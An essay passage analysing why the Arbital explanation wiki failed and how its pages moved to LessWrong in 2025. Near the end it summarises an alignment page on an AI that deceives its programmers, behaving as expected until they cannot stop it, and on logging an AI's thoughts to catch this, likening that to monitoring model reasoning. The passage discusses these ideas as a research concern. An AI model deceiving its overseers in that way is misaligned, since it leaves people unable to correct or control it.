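The first assumption was the riskiest, because every version of Arbital depended on it. The team held its writing party in 2016, after more than a year of programming, but it could have held one in January 2015 with an ordinary shared document. An explanation took about ten hours to write, so the team would have known within weeks whether its friends would write any.

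Another commenter thought it would have been enough to ask people whether they would create content. Their answers would probably have been misleading, as the early enthusiasm for the debate platform was. The test in edanm's version is better because people would have to write a page, which takes more effort than saying yes.

Yudkowsky could still have reasonably objected that someone who won't write in a shared document for no reward might write on a site that gave them credit and standing. But the team could have provided some of those rewards without a site. It could have put each writer's name at the top, found them a reader who wanted to learn the subject, and passed on that reader's questions and thanks. It couldn't have given them a reputation among thousands of users, so if Yudkowsky's solution depended on one, only a large site could have tested it fully.

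Andreev argued in his defence that a working product would let the team try many things, although in practice it tried only a few. When someone commented on his 2017 post that Arbital was an expensive way to test demand, Andreev said he had cheaper plans for Arbital 2.0, including interviews with bloggers, but that "sometimes you just have to go ahead and build the thing". For his part, edanm added that Arbital's failure didn't prove him right, since most startups fail.

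### What Andreev would have done instead

By 2018 Andreev mostly agreed with his critics. He thought he should have lined up users before he started, or at least looked for them once the private beta was ready. He called this a "greedy" strategy, meaning the team would take whatever users it could get instead of working through its five problems in order. For example, the team could have moved MIRI's Agent Foundations forum to Arbital, even though the plan left debate for later.

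He thought the team should have stopped most of its programming in 2016 and concentrated on finding users. He had considered several times that year whether to turn the site into a platform for mathematics blogs, but the idea seemed too far from the plan for a wiki. He came to think the team needed to recruit established bloggers and have someone find and talk to users full time.

Andreev also explained why he had been willing to build for Yudkowsky alone. Paul Graham, a startup investor, had written that a founder can begin with a single user. Andreev understood this to require someone who uses the product heavily and is fairly typical of later users. Yudkowsky didn't use many of the features he asked for, and hardly anyone else writes explanations as long and complex as his. The closest group Andreev could think of was college textbook writers.

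The printed screens would have taken a month or two to make. He never made them, partly because he disliked that kind of work and partly because the real product always seemed only a month or two away. A commenter described the same feeling about his own startup's software, on which he had planned to spend three or four months. After more than a year, he still felt he was a month or two from releasing it.

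Andreev tried the new approach with Arbital 2.0. The mathematics bloggers he emailed were encouraging, but people had been encouraging about the first Arbital too, and he stopped before finding out how many of the bloggers would move.

### Whether openness would have produced alignment pages

Far more people created pages about mathematics on Arbital than created pages about alignment. This is roughly what the critics would expect, since Arbital took public submissions on mathematics but not on alignment. But a gap would also be expected because more people know mathematics than alignment.

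The private beta is better evidence. The people best able to write about alignment in 2015 were mostly at MIRI or already in touch with it, and MIRI's staff were the first outsiders to get access. Even with access, they took many months to start using the site, and few ever created an alignment page, which a lack of invitations can't explain.

So opening the site to everyone would probably not have been enough to produce many more expert pages in those two years. It would have done more to bring in readers, questions and small corrections, which make writing more rewarding. Some readers might also have become experts later. People had learned about alignment on LessWrong for years before anyone paid them to work on it, and an open, fast-loading Arbital might have attracted the same sort of people. The site shut down too soon for anyone to know. Readers in general weren't invited to edit the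 alignment pages until 2025, when *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* appeared.

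## The view that long linked explanations resist shared authorship

Someone who had found Arbital, knew the subject and wanted to write still had to decide how much of an explanation to take on. Yuan saw two ways to contribute to a long sequence of pages and disliked both.

If he wrote only a few of the pages and left the rest to other people, whether readers understood his pages would depend on explanations he hadn't checked. He would also have to follow someone else's way of presenting the subject, even if he thought he had a better one.

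He could also write the whole sequence, but to write the eighth page, he would have to keep the first seven in mind and guess what might still confuse someone who had read them. That took more effort than he was willing to make casually, especially for an abstract audience. He thought it would have felt different if someone had asked him to explain logarithms to Alice, then Bob, then Charlie, because that would have been like answering a series of related questions on Math StackExchange.

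Andreev, posting as alexei, replied that it was now even clearer to him that collaborative explanation is "just not a thing that can easily work". If he was right, better rewards, finished software and an open site would only have given more people the same unattractive choice.

Yuan never tried to write a sequence for Arbital, so he was predicting how it would feel. About a dozen people did write there regularly. But according to the *Arbital postmortem*, they wanted to write explanations for themselves and their friends, so they may have had specific people in mind.

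Wikipedia's writers don't know their readers either, and one commenter wondered whether Arbital differed because its pages came in sequences. That seems plausible. If Wikipedia gives the wrong population for Melbourne, a passing reader can correct it without reading any other article. Another commenter thought that the urge to fix errors like this is how many people get involved. But an explanation can be accurate and still fail because the reader hasn't met one of its terms. To fix it, an editor has to know what the reader has already seen.

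### Four pages by four people

Suppose four people write a short course on the disease problem from Arbital's Bayes guide. Maria explains odds, Tom explains likelihood ratios, Priya multiplies the two to get Bayes' rule, and Leo restates the rule in bits, using base-2 logarithms. Maria's page gives the odds of illness as 1 : 4, since one person in five is sick, and Tom's page gives the likelihood ratio of a positive test as 3 : 1.

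Maria then decides that readers will find odds easier if she quotes them as odds against, as bookmakers do. She changes her page to 4 : 1, but nobody edits the other three pages.

| Page | Before Maria's edit | After Maria's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, odds | 1 : 4 for illness | 4 : 1 against illness |
| Tom, likelihood ratios | 3 : 1 | 3 : 1 |
| Priya, Bayes' rule | 3 : 4 for illness, a 43% chance | 12 : 1 against illness, an 8% chance |
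| Leo, evidence in bits | −2 + 1.58 = −0.42, a 43% chance | 2 + 1.58 = 3.58, a 92% chance |

A reader who applies Priya's page to Maria's new odds will conclude that a positive test lowers the chance of illness from 20% to 8%, when the right answer is still 43%. If they go on to Leo's page, where a positive total means the person is probably sick, they will get 92%.

Maria's new page is correct and might even be the better introduction. Arbital's software wouldn't have detected a problem, because her page would still teach the requisite "odds" and Priya's would still require it. Requisites recorded which concepts a reader knew, but not which definitions they had learned.

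A single author could have fixed all four pages in an afternoon, and would probably have remembered the multiplication before changing the odds. With four authors, someone has to notice the clash and either persuade Maria to change her page back or get the other three to rewrite theirs. Maria could also create a separate requisite for odds against, but then someone would have to write new versions of the later pages to match.

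The same problem could arise before anyone edited an existing page. Andreev told new authors without a topic of their own that the easiest way to contribute was to fill in a missing page. But if five writers had already linked to that page, they might have made different assumptions about the concept it was meant to explain.

### Why 30 pages were too few

Andreev wrote in the *Arbital postmortem* that modular explanations are very hard to write, and "doubly so" when they have to form a coherent sequence. The requisites system was revised many times and ended up with a lot of edge cases, and he thought the 30 or so pages didn't provide enough dense content to test it.

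A long linked explanation is hard to check when each concept has three versions for different readers. Thirty pages then cover only ten concepts, and a sequence of four concepts has 81 possible routes (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Each pair of neighbouring concepts can be joined in nine ways, so someone has to check 27 joins between pages. Even that doesn't show whether an example from the first page makes sense on the fourth. If the 30 pages all cover different concepts, there are far fewer joins to check, but the software can't choose a version to suit the reader.

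The team could test personalised routes on a very small subject or cover a larger one with a single route. Arbital's two showpieces, Yudkowsky's Bayes guide and Soares's logarithm guide, didn't require several people to agree on a sequence.

This fits the view that shared authorship was the obstacle, but it isn't strong evidence. The team had asked two unusually capable people to show what the site could do, and it never had a large set of linked pages by many authors to compare with theirs. The 30 pages do show that linking explanations took a lot of work, even on a small scale and even when the people who built the software did the linking.

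### Too many versions and too many ways to divide a subject

In 2024 Habryka was considering importing Arbital's pages into LessWrong and wanted to encourage more writing of that kind. He discussed the idea with the writer Gwern Branwen, who published the exchange as *Proposal*.

Gwern warned that wikis with several versions of each page are hard to design. He said people get tired of Wikipedia's need for consensus and start a wiki where everyone can have their own version of an entry. These wikis usually have so few editors that the creators of the extra versions soon abandon them, and then the whole wiki fails. He added, "See also: Arbital". The successful wikis he knew of had one shared version of each page, mostly edited by a small group, such as the most devoted fans of a series or the moderators of a Reddit forum.

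Arbital only partly fits this description. Gwern was mainly thinking of wikis for people with minority views, whereas many of Arbital's versions were for readers with different backgrounds. A beginner's page on derivatives doesn't compete with an expert's. But a small group of writers who write three versions of everything still cover only a third as many subjects. Gwern's argument assumes a shortage of editors, so it can explain why the shortage hurt Arbital more than it would have hurt an ordinary wiki, but not why there was a shortage.

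Habryka was more concerned about how a subject divides into pages. He thought shared wikis thrive where the division is obvious and decay where people can reasonably divide the subject in many ways. Video games suit wikis because their programmers have usually already divided them into parts. The code probably has separate categories for enemies, attack patterns and levels, and the wiki can copy them.

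Alignment in 2016 was much more like Habryka's second kind of subject. Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't expect the same kind of AI, as their argument under "Nearest unblocked strategy" shows. To write a page together on how to correct an AI, they would first have had to agree on what kind of AI it was.

The divisions weren't obvious within Yudkowsky's own work either. "Unforeseen maximum" appears in three places in his hierarchy. He could settle the categories himself and keep writing, but a second author would have had to accept them or argue with him.

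People with different views did sometimes produce something together. Andreev's best recent example of a debate summarised for the public was one between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Jessica Taylor mediated the discussion and then wrote it up, so one person did the writing even though the ideas came from several.

Shared authorship should have been easier in mathematics, since mathematicians mostly agree on their definitions. Many more people created pages about it, and in *What's up with Arbital?* Andreev said the site had ended up with "some decent posts on abstract algebra". But Arbital ran short of writers on mathematics too. Agreed definitions also don't settle how to teach a subject. One writer might introduce logarithms as the inverse of exponentiation, and another by counting the digits in a number. Both would be right, but a later page that relied on counting digits would confuse people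 who had read only the first writer's introduction.

Habryka's argument therefore explains more about the alignment pages than about the mathematics pages. He offered it as an impression. Popular games also have far more fans than alignment had researchers, which would help their wikis regardless of how the subject divides into parts.

### Whether Arbital was a tool for one writer

The software may have made shared authorship harder than necessary, because the team had designed it around Yudkowsky. In 2017 a software engineer asked why Arbital was trying to be an encyclopedia, a debate system and a blogging site at once. Someone, evidently Andreev, answered that Yudkowsky had wanted all of those features and was "using basically all of them". Less than a year later, Andreev complained in the *Arbital postmortem* about features that nobody used, "including Eliezer".

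The two statements may not conflict. The engineer had asked about three broad functions, and Yudkowsky could have used all three while ignoring many of the smaller features inside them, probably including the private copies of the site. If the statements do conflict, the later one deserves more weight, since Yudkowsky reviewed it before publication and Andreev was by then no longer inviting people to use the site.

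Either way, Yudkowsky was unusual in having taken Yuan's second option and written nearly everything himself. When he linked one alignment page to another, he usually knew what both pages said, so links saved him from repeating himself, whereas a newcomer who made the same link was relying on a stranger's explanation.

The commenter who thought Arbital's concepts were tiring to learn also thought that services generally turn out badly when they let users build their own structure through a complicated interface. He advised making a simple version popular first and letting enthusiasts write their own additions, which the platform can then adopt. He gave popular online games and social networks as examples.

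Even on a plain website, Yuan would have had to choose between relying on other people's pages and writing the whole sequence himself. A simpler Arbital would have been easier to start using, but his objections had little to do with the interface.

### Giving each writer a version

Lenses, the alternative versions that Arbital displayed as tabs, partly answered Yuan's worry about framing. A commenter on *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, apparently a member of the LessWrong team, explained lenses as a response to what they saw as the central problem of any wiki, which is deciding which edits to accept. People who know a subject well often look at a Wikipedia article and think they could write a much better one. But if they rewrite it, the previous editor is likely to be attached to the old version and try to restore it.

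With lenses, the newcomer can leave the old page alone and let readers choose between the two. The commenter also thought that wikis suffer because everything sounds as if a committee wrote it, and that lenses would give individual authors more freedom. In a joking footnote, the commenter added that the problem of "does anyone care about this wiki?" has to be solved first.

Lenses are most useful when several people want to write the same page. With about a dozen regular writers, Arbital had more missing pages than competing ones, and nobody in the postmortem thread complained that other users had overwritten their work.

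Lenses also solve the problem on only one page. Maria could have put her bookmaker's odds in a lens and left the original alone, which would have been fine for most readers. But if both versions taught the same requisite, anyone who learned it from the lens would still have got the wrong answer on Priya's page. Other commenters on the announcement disagreed about whether a lens was one person's view of a subject or a version for a certain audience, such as programmers or professors. The difference matters in a long sequence because people who disagree about a subject are more likely to define its terms differently than people who are writing for different audiences.

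LessWrong now lets people write lenses for new pages, but it imported Arbital's paths and prerequisites as read-only. It also set a higher bar for edits to the best Arbital pages, especially those in a "single author" voice. So someone who disagrees with one of Yudkowsky's pages will probably find it easier to add a lens than to change his text.

Gwern suggested a different arrangement in *Proposal*. Each subject would have a shared entry at the top, which anyone could edit as on an ordinary wiki. Below it, each user could add signed entries that no one else could edit, to criticise the shared entry, collect links or leave a short note. Gwern had a personal reason to want this protection, since he had stopped editing the English Wikipedia partly because other editors kept removing interesting quotations and humorous captions.

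Habryka worried that this ignored the problem of dividing up the subject. Gwern replied that a signed entry wouldn't need a shared one above it. For example, the alignment researcher TurnTrout could create an entry called "Reward is not the optimization target" and use it to organise his posts on the idea. If the phrase became common jargon, someone could copy his text into a shared entry for everyone to edit. People could therefore try out their own categories before anyone had to agree on them.

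This system also has several versions of each page, so Gwern had to address his own objection. He hoped people would write the signed entries in small steps while commenting on the forum, as they do with tweets, so that nobody would have to commit to a big essay. He knew of no site that had successfully combined a forum and a wiki, and he didn't expect it to be easy.

Habryka doubted that a shared wiki would ever produce an article like Gwern's essay on the mistakes that Light, the main character of *Death Note*, makes while trying to stay anonymous. Gwern agreed that most of it wouldn't work as a wiki page, because he had written it as a single definitive piece and had considered it finished since about 2013. But he thought others could usefully add to its long list of ways to identify people or leak information from computers.

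The paragraphs of a long argument depend on earlier ones, while an item on a list can usually stand alone. An Arbital sequence was more like a long argument than a list. Gwern's system would give Yuan a signed page where he could explain the subject his own way, but it wouldn't arrange anyone's pages in an order that a beginner could follow.

### The Stacks Project and its editor

The Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, is a very long, densely linked explanation with many contributors. Algebraic geometry is the study of shapes that polynomial equations describe, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. Johan de Jong, a mathematician at Columbia University, started the project in 2008. Martineau (2022), in *This Wikipedia of Algebraic Geometry Will Forever Be Incomplete. That’s the Point*, put its length at 7,300 pages in 114 chapters. Its short sections link to the results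 they depend on, and each result has a permanent tag so that links still work when the numbering changes.

A commenter in the 2017 thread had heard Arbital described as "the Stacks Project, but for everything". Someone replied that this was a decent description of part of the team's first approach. The commenter also wondered whether extending the Stacks Project to cover all of mathematics would be better, and which of Arbital's difficulties would remain.

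But the project isn't open in the way Wikipedia is. In *About*, de Jong calls it "a collaborative effort, but not a wiki", and compares it to open-source software, where a maintainer decides which changes to accept. De Jong is the maintainer, and according to Martineau, he reads every line that goes in and gets very mad when a former student calls the project "Stackopedia". Another former student said that without de Jong there would be no Stacks Project.

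More than 650 people have contributed, but many of them may have written very little. De Jong explains in *Contributors* that people can get onto the list by commenting on a typo they found. The Stacks project's *Attribution* is a better guide to the larger contributions. It credits other people with seven chapters or the material behind them, including a chapter from a paper by Bhargav Bhatt and Peter Scholze and two from notes that three people took in a course. Seven of its 18 entries are for "initial" versions, which suggests that someone revised them later. *Attribution* lists only a selection, so the share of outside work is higher than seven chapters in 114.

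Recent activity is just as uneven. Open Hub's *stacks project*, which tracks changes to the source files, counted 142 sets of changes and seven contributors in the year to April 2024. One contributor made 90 of them in the last month. These counts understate the help de Jong gets, because whoever enters a correction may be acting on someone else's email.

The Stacks Project shows that many people can contribute to a long linked explanation if one editor takes responsibility for the whole. This removes part of Yuan's dilemma. Because de Jong has read every section, someone who writes one doesn't have to vet the others or hold the whole work in mind. If Maria changed a definition, de Jong could reject the edit or fix the later pages. Even so, Martineau listed aligning definitions among the work he still had to do.

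This takes an enormous amount of one person's time. De Jong's colleagues told Martineau that tenure was essential to the project's success because it freed him from the pressure to publish. The model has spread to topology with a similar site, Kerodon, but it took another mathematician, Jacob Lurie, to create it. Covering all of mathematics this way would probably take an editor like de Jong or Lurie for every field. The Stacks Project also avoids one of Arbital's hardest tasks, writing separate versions for beginners and experts.

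Yudkowsky was the obvious candidate for such an editor in alignment. MIRI already paid him to write about the subject, and he knew the existing pages better than anyone. Other researchers could have sent him first drafts, as Bhatt and others did for de Jong, and he could have edited them to fit. But de Jong can reject a lemma by pointing to a gap in its proof, whereas Christiano's disagreement with "Nearest unblocked strategy" depended on what kind of AI people would build, which neither he nor Yudkowsky could prove.

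## How the pages were saved and moved to LessWrong

Arbital never had an editor like de Jong, and after the company closed in 2018 the site no longer had a full-time programmer either. Around that time Patrick Stevens, who had created about 35 of the mathematics pages, asked for a copy of the site's data. He later recalled that the answer was "Too Difficult", and he didn't get round to copying the pages himself.

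The site kept getting worse, and by early 2025 visitors couldn't register or log in. Pages loaded slowly or not at all. Yudkowsky, at least, seems to have kept his access longer than most, as he edited a page as late as November 2023.

### Copies made by readers

Stevens told his story in a comment thanking Emma Borhanian, who posts on LessWrong as emmab and had just published an archive of Arbital, which he had not done. Borhanian's first archive, from 2019, was a set of plain web pages that people could download and read offline. One reader noticed that it lacked Yudkowsky's introductory dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that needs unlimited computing power. The original page on Arbital returned only an error.

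By 28 June 2019 the same reader had found the dialogue in the second version of the archive, which also had properly formatted mathematics and working links between pages. It included the raw data from Arbital and the program that turned the data into web pages, so anyone could rebuild the archive without visiting the original site. emmab disabled the part of the program that downloaded pages and at first kept the code off the code-sharing site GitHub, asking people not to download everything again without good reason. Some readers voted this down, and Borhanian later published the code for the archive, not for Arbital itself, on GitHub.

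Obormot.net hosts a copy of the archive, including the comment threads, which contain some of the best criticism of the alignment pages. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, for example, Anton Geraschenko agrees that it is unreasonable to think every intelligent agent must end up with the same goals, but he denies that this view is the only alternative to the orthogonality thesis. He also reads Yudkowsky as conceding, in one of his arguments, that the thesis may be false under reasonable assumptions, though he admits that this reading is skewed.

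A static copy can't do much of what Arbital's software did. It can show that a page requires another page, but it can't record what a reader knows or use that to build a path through the pages. Nobody can vote, like a page or correct a mistake.

The other mirror belongs to GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer for LessWrong. According to Bloom's *GreaterWrong Meta*, two LessWrong users, clone of saturn and Said Achmiz, maintain it independently. Achmiz had questioned Yudkowsky's control over Arbital in the postmortem thread. GreaterWrong focuses on speed and usability, the areas where the original Arbital site was weakest by then. In a comment on *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, someone who was apparently on the LessWrong team was glad to have the mirror for linking to pages but noted that it lacked a large fraction of Arbital's features, including the controls for switching between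 lenses and the claims that users could vote on.

The mirrors preserved the text faithfully. For example, GreaterWrong's copy of Arbital's page on the nearest unblocked strategy still opens with someone's reminder to link to an "epistemic version" of the idea, followed by the address of a LessWrong comment about the Kennedy assassination.

### The import of February 2025

The LessWrong team had been thinking about taking over the pages since at least 2024, when Habryka discussed it with Gwern. In February 2025 the team, working with MIRI, moved all the public pages to LessWrong.

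LessWrong had prepared for the move by redesigning its wiki pages a few weeks earlier, partly to find bugs and partly "to see how many people complained". It also began letting users create wiki articles that weren't also labels for posts. LessWrong's wikitags can be articles, labels or both, but users previously couldn't create one that was only an article. The change suited Arbital better because a title such as "You can't get the coffee if you're dead" works well for an explanation, but few people would want to use it as a label for their posts.

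The team also promised to redirect arbital.com addresses to the matching pages on LessWrong once Yudkowsky had signed off. It hoped to finish within a few weeks but warned that his approval might require non-trivial changes to the features. It is unclear whether the redirect ever happened. Without it, anyone following a link from an old blog post or paper would have no reason to look for the page on LessWrong.

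Some links inside the pages broke too. A reader of LessWrong's copy of "Context disaster" complained of "lots of null Arbital links" that didn't even lead to a stub. Another reader found typos in the page on category theory and suspected that the import had dropped the plural endings from words that used to be links.

Some of the features became ordinary parts of LessWrong that anyone could use. The team brought over the others only to keep the imported pages intact.

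| Arbital feature | On LessWrong | What it means for a new page |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Working | Anyone can add another version as a tab |
| Summaries | Working | The writer can replace the default preview with one or more others |
| Red links | Working | The writer can link to a page that nobody has written yet |
| Likes | Working | Likes move the page up the site's list of concepts |
| Claims | Working | The writer can include a proposition for readers to vote on |
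| Paths | Read-only | The writer can't add the page to a guided sequence |
| Requisites | Read-only | The writer can't record what the page requires or teaches |
| Page speeds | Read-only | The writer can't mark the page as a faster or slower version of another |

Claims were easy to bring back because LessWrong had once had an almost identical feature. Writers could put interactive predictions in their posts through a service run by Ought, a nonprofit research lab. When Ought shut the service down, LessWrong froze the existing predictions.

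On Arbital, a like earned the author karma, but on LessWrong, a like on a wiki page doesn't affect anyone's karma. It only affects the order of the list of concepts, where each page is ranked by the score of its most popular lens. If a page has 30 points but one of its lenses has 50, it appears above a page with 40. The early order mostly reflected the taste of Ben Pace and another team member, who had gone through the pages and liked the ones they wanted to promote.

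The read-only features are the ones meant to make Arbital better than an ordinary wiki. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* still lists "Paperclip maximizer" as a requirement at the top. Someone writing a new page can link to "Paperclip maximizer" but can't list it as a requirement. A teacher with a better introduction to odds can't add it to the Bayes guide as a new step. The closest option is to add it as a lens on the existing page, which doesn't change the route through the guide.

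So Arbital's requisites are now a historical record. LessWrong could hardly have offered them for new pages without also adopting the system for building paths, the one part Andreev had thought would be hard to copy.

### Editing under the new rules

The team welcomed edits, especially to stubs, unfinished pages and red links. It did not say how to tell which of Arbital's pages faced the higher bar for edits, but most of Yudkowsky's alignment pages seem to be among them.

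The rule keeps well-meaning editors from damaging good writing, but it also makes the most popular pages the hardest to change, so newcomers can most easily edit the pages with the fewest readers. They can write a lens for a popular page instead, but that takes much longer than fixing a paragraph. One commenter couldn't find the button for creating a lens, though it appeared in the page's menu soon afterwards.

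Other early users asked for features that mattered for keeping editors. One wanted a prominent list of recent changes, saying that an editing community would treat it as "their home" and use it to encourage each other. Another wanted a list of the articles a person had contributed to, as Yuan probably would have, since he had missed getting credit for his work on Arbital. User profiles showed every edit separately, so fifty small changes to one page would fill the list. The reply was that no list of articles existed yet, but that it was "an obvious sort of thing to want".

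Commenting was also awkward. When a reader who wanted to dispute Yudkowsky's page on instrumental and terminal goals pressed the comment button, the article was replaced by an invitation to discuss "the wikitag" and propose changes. A member of the team agreed that this needed work, but thought comments should be less prominent on wiki pages than on posts because more of them would be out of date. That was a reasonable concern, but Christiano's comment on "Nearest unblocked strategy" had led Yudkowsky to promise a correction to the page, and a reader with a similar objection in 2025 would have had to write it without seeing the text.

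Most people in the thread were grateful. One was excited about the improvements to the wiki and added, "Might write some," the kind of tentative offer Andreev had often heard in 2016.

### A reading list for everyone

Arbital's pages had no fixed reading order, since the software was supposed to work one out for each reader. After the import, the LessWrong team made a single reading list for everybody, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, and published it as both a wiki page and a post so more people would see it.

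The team first picked about twenty pages it found most engaging and valuable, then ordered them by its own taste and feedback from paid test readers. The finished list has 38 entries. The first 19, starting with "AI safety mindset", are the ones the team considered "a good reading experience". The other 19 are of high quality but harder or of less general interest. They start with uncountable infinities, the axiom of choice and category theory, then return to alignment. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection or the order.

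The team ordered the pages by "Top Hits", with the condition that someone reading from the top shouldn't miss any major prerequisites. This was roughly what Arbital's path software had been meant to do, but the team did it by hand, using paid readers instead of recorded requisites. The order mostly works, though where the two aims conflicted, the team seems to have put the hits ahead of the prerequisites. "Hard problem of corrigibility" is fifth, while "Corrigibility", the page that introduces the basic idea, is fifteenth. "Context disaster" is third and uses Goodhart's Curse, which doesn't get its own entry until number 31. A beginner can probably manage, because the pages include short explanations as they go.

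"Advanced agent properties" also appears twice by mistake, at 13 and 24, with different descriptions. The duplicate was still in LessWrong's wiki version in August 2026, a year and a half after publication, although readers are supposed to be able to fix errors in a wiki page.

### Edits since the import

The edit histories of three of the best-known alignment pages suggest that the import didn't lead to much editing. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a page that LessWrong's users wrote themselves.

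| Page | Origin | Latest edit | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Arbital | 19 February 2025 | RobertM |
| Orthogonality Thesis | Arbital | 20 February 2025 | Morpheus |
| Corrigibility | Arbital | 23 March 2025 | Mateusz Bagiński |
| Goodhart's Law | LessWrong | 14 July 2026 | Xylix |

The date for the orthogonality page comes from its history as of September 2025, and the other dates were current in 2026. The edit to LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* came a few hours before the team published its reading list, so it was probably part of the preparations. The edit to Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* added 23 characters and removed 22, about enough to fix a link. LessWrong's *Corrigibility* was edited a month after the move, but apparently not in the following year.

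Three pages are a small sample out of hundreds, the dates may not reflect new lenses, and the higher bar would discourage people most on these pages. But alignment researchers use the ideas on these pages all the time, so if readers had been eager to improve the Arbital material, some of that work should have shown up here.

LessWrong's users still edited some wiki pages. One was *Goodhart's Law*, which had no single author whose voice an editor needed to preserve. In April 2025 it had gone two years without an edit and contained a clumsy sentence about how a proxy "will breakdown" when a powerful AI optimises for it. By July 2026 somebody had split and corrected that sentence, and the page also explained why the breakdown happens.

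The orthogonality page changed more before the import than after it. In November 2023 Yudkowsky made an edit that, judging by its size, reworded the strong form of the thesis. The earlier text said there was no extra difficulty in "creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal" beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The new text refers to "the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal".

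The old version could be taken to mean that engineers would find it equally easy to give an AI any goal. The new one means only that minds with such goals are possible and needn't be twisted or unusually complicated. Someone can accept this and still think that a particular training method will produce some goals far more readily than others.

Yudkowsky still writes for LessWrong, though he now writes posts rather than wiki pages. His posts from spring 2026 include "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction" and "Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The second sounds like the title of one of his concept pages from ten years earlier.

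### How the pages have aged

Most of the arguments don't depend on when someone reads them. "Instrumental convergence", for example, makes a claim about possible agents and explicitly does not forecast what a given laboratory will build. Better AI doesn't make the claim obsolete, though it gives people more systems to test it on.

The page's remarks about current technology are out of date. It still says that "as of 2016" machine learning wasn't advanced enough to show the predicted behaviour. One reason it gives is that an AI won't automatically seek more computing power unless it understands that it is a program and that it would achieve more with more resources. Good language models can now explain both points.

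The same passage describes a second possibility that holds up much better. Programmers might give a system more computing power, see it do better, and reinforce the behaviour that went with it. The system could then pick up resource-seeking habits through training, without working out why resources are useful. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement, so this aside, written in the 2010s, has become one of the more relevant parts of the page.

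Moving the pages has also made their age harder to see. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists the page in a database as Yudkowsky (2025), *Instrumental Convergence*, published by LessWrong. A scholar who relied on that entry would date the judgement about machine learning nine years too late.

The name of the "Context disaster" page is a different problem. The page doesn't use the modern term, "misgeneralization", so anyone who searches for that word could easily miss it. In November 2026, the copy of *Context disaster* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment researchers, still had a footnote inviting readers to suggest a better phrase.

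The two terms also don't match exactly. The page gives three ways for an AI's good behaviour to break down as it becomes more capable:

- The AI gets new options. An AI that wants smiles does its job well while that is the best way to make people smile, and later finds that it can fill galaxies with tiny smiley faces.
- The AI deceives its programmers. It knows that they want something else, and it behaves as they expect until they can no longer stop it.
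- Some part of the system does something strange when it runs with far more computing power.

"Misgeneralization" fits the first of these best, particularly when the AI has learned a rule that works only for the options it met in training. It fits the second poorly, because a deceptive AI may understand what its programmers want and use that understanding to fool them.

The section on deception is probably the most useful part today, because it is about how much anyone can learn from testing an AI. Yudkowsky compares the problem to dealing with a stranger who is supposed to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday but could steal ten billion instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help, since a con man would hand them over as readily as an honest person. In the terms of the Bayes guide, the likelihood ratio is about 1 : 1, so if the odds that he is a con man were 1 :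 4 on Monday, they are still 1 : 4 after any number of five-dollar bills.

The page recommends getting evidence by keeping a permanent log of the AI's thoughts, in order to catch the first intention to hide something before the AI has learned to hide it. Developers of language models now do something similar when they monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, although that reasoning isn't necessarily a complete record of the model's thoughts.

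None of the 38 entries on the reading list is about language models, and Arbital's index by editor doesn't seem to contain a page about them either, which is unsurprising for material from 2015 to 2017. The closest title in the index is probably "Natural language understanding of 'right' will yield normativity", which is about what would happen if someone told an advanced AI to do the "right" thing. The typical AI in these pages has a utility function that its programmers write down and then patch. Companies instead train language models on huge amounts of text and then on feedback, so readers have to work out for themselves which arguments carry over, and a lens would be a natural place to do that.

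## Evidence that separates the four explanations

Since 2025 anyone with a LessWrong account has been able to add to Arbital's pages, yet the best-known ones have hardly changed. This counts a little against the view that Arbital failed because it stayed closed. But it isn't a fair test, because Yudkowsky had already finished most of those pages. Wikis that still had most of their pages left to write would be better comparisons, especially if their readers resembled Arbital's.

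The four explanations overlap. Evidence that rewards attract writers would support both Andreev's explanation and Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky's unbuilt design was supposed to include incentives. The two explanations differ on how much a site has to build. If people only lacked a reason to write, money, thanks or credit should help on any website, but if they needed Yudkowsky's full design, adding a single reward to ordinary software might do nothing.

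If the problem was that the site was closed, an open invitation to a large readership should bring in writers without any new rewards. If the problem was sharing the work of writing long, linked explanations, people should be willing to write short, separate pages, but anything longer should come from one author or depend on one editor.

| Main obstacle | Open site with many readers | Rewards on ordinary software | Evidence against it |
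|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reason to write | Few writers | Many more writers | Rewarded people still don't write |
| Unfinished design | Few writers | Little or no change | Plain software attracts plenty of writers |
| Closed doors | Many writers | Hardly needed | Readers know they can write, and don't |
| Shared authorship | Many short pages, few long ones | More pages, but one person behind each long explanation | Equal authors finish a long sequence, or people avoid short pages too |

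Nobody can test the unfinished design directly, but the other three explanations have had some reasonable tests.

### Votes on wiki edits

LessWrong used to let people vote on each revision of a wiki page. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team wanted a feedback loop that would reward good contributions, but it "didn't quite work out". The Effective Altruism Forum, which shares some code with LessWrong, also let users vote on wiki edits. Its lead wiki editor, Pablo Stafforini, expected the votes to help and was somewhat surprised when they didn't seem to make any difference.

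Unlike Arbital, both sites had plenty of people who liked writing and collecting votes. But those people could get far more attention by writing a forum post under their own name. A vote on a revision was a small reward by comparison, and few readers of a wiki page look at individual revisions. On Arbital, Yuan had missed hearing from readers he had helped, but a vote on a revision could come from another editor who approved of the new heading.

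So the votes are evidence against the idea that a few points are enough, and weaker evidence against rewards in general. They also count slightly against Yudkowsky's explanation, because the planned "karma and dominion system" would have relied on scores too. He could answer that karma on Arbital was meant to give people real authority.

The LessWrong team also noticed that even if the votes had encouraged editors, they wouldn't have helped readers identify good pages. The likes that replaced them do help readers with this but earn editors no karma, so LessWrong now offers less of this kind of reward than before.

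### A wiki with a paid editor

Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. Many of them are interested in AI risk, and the movement's forum shares quite a few readers with LessWrong. The forum's wiki was the latest of several attempts to build one for the movement, and unlike most of the others, it had a paid lead editor.

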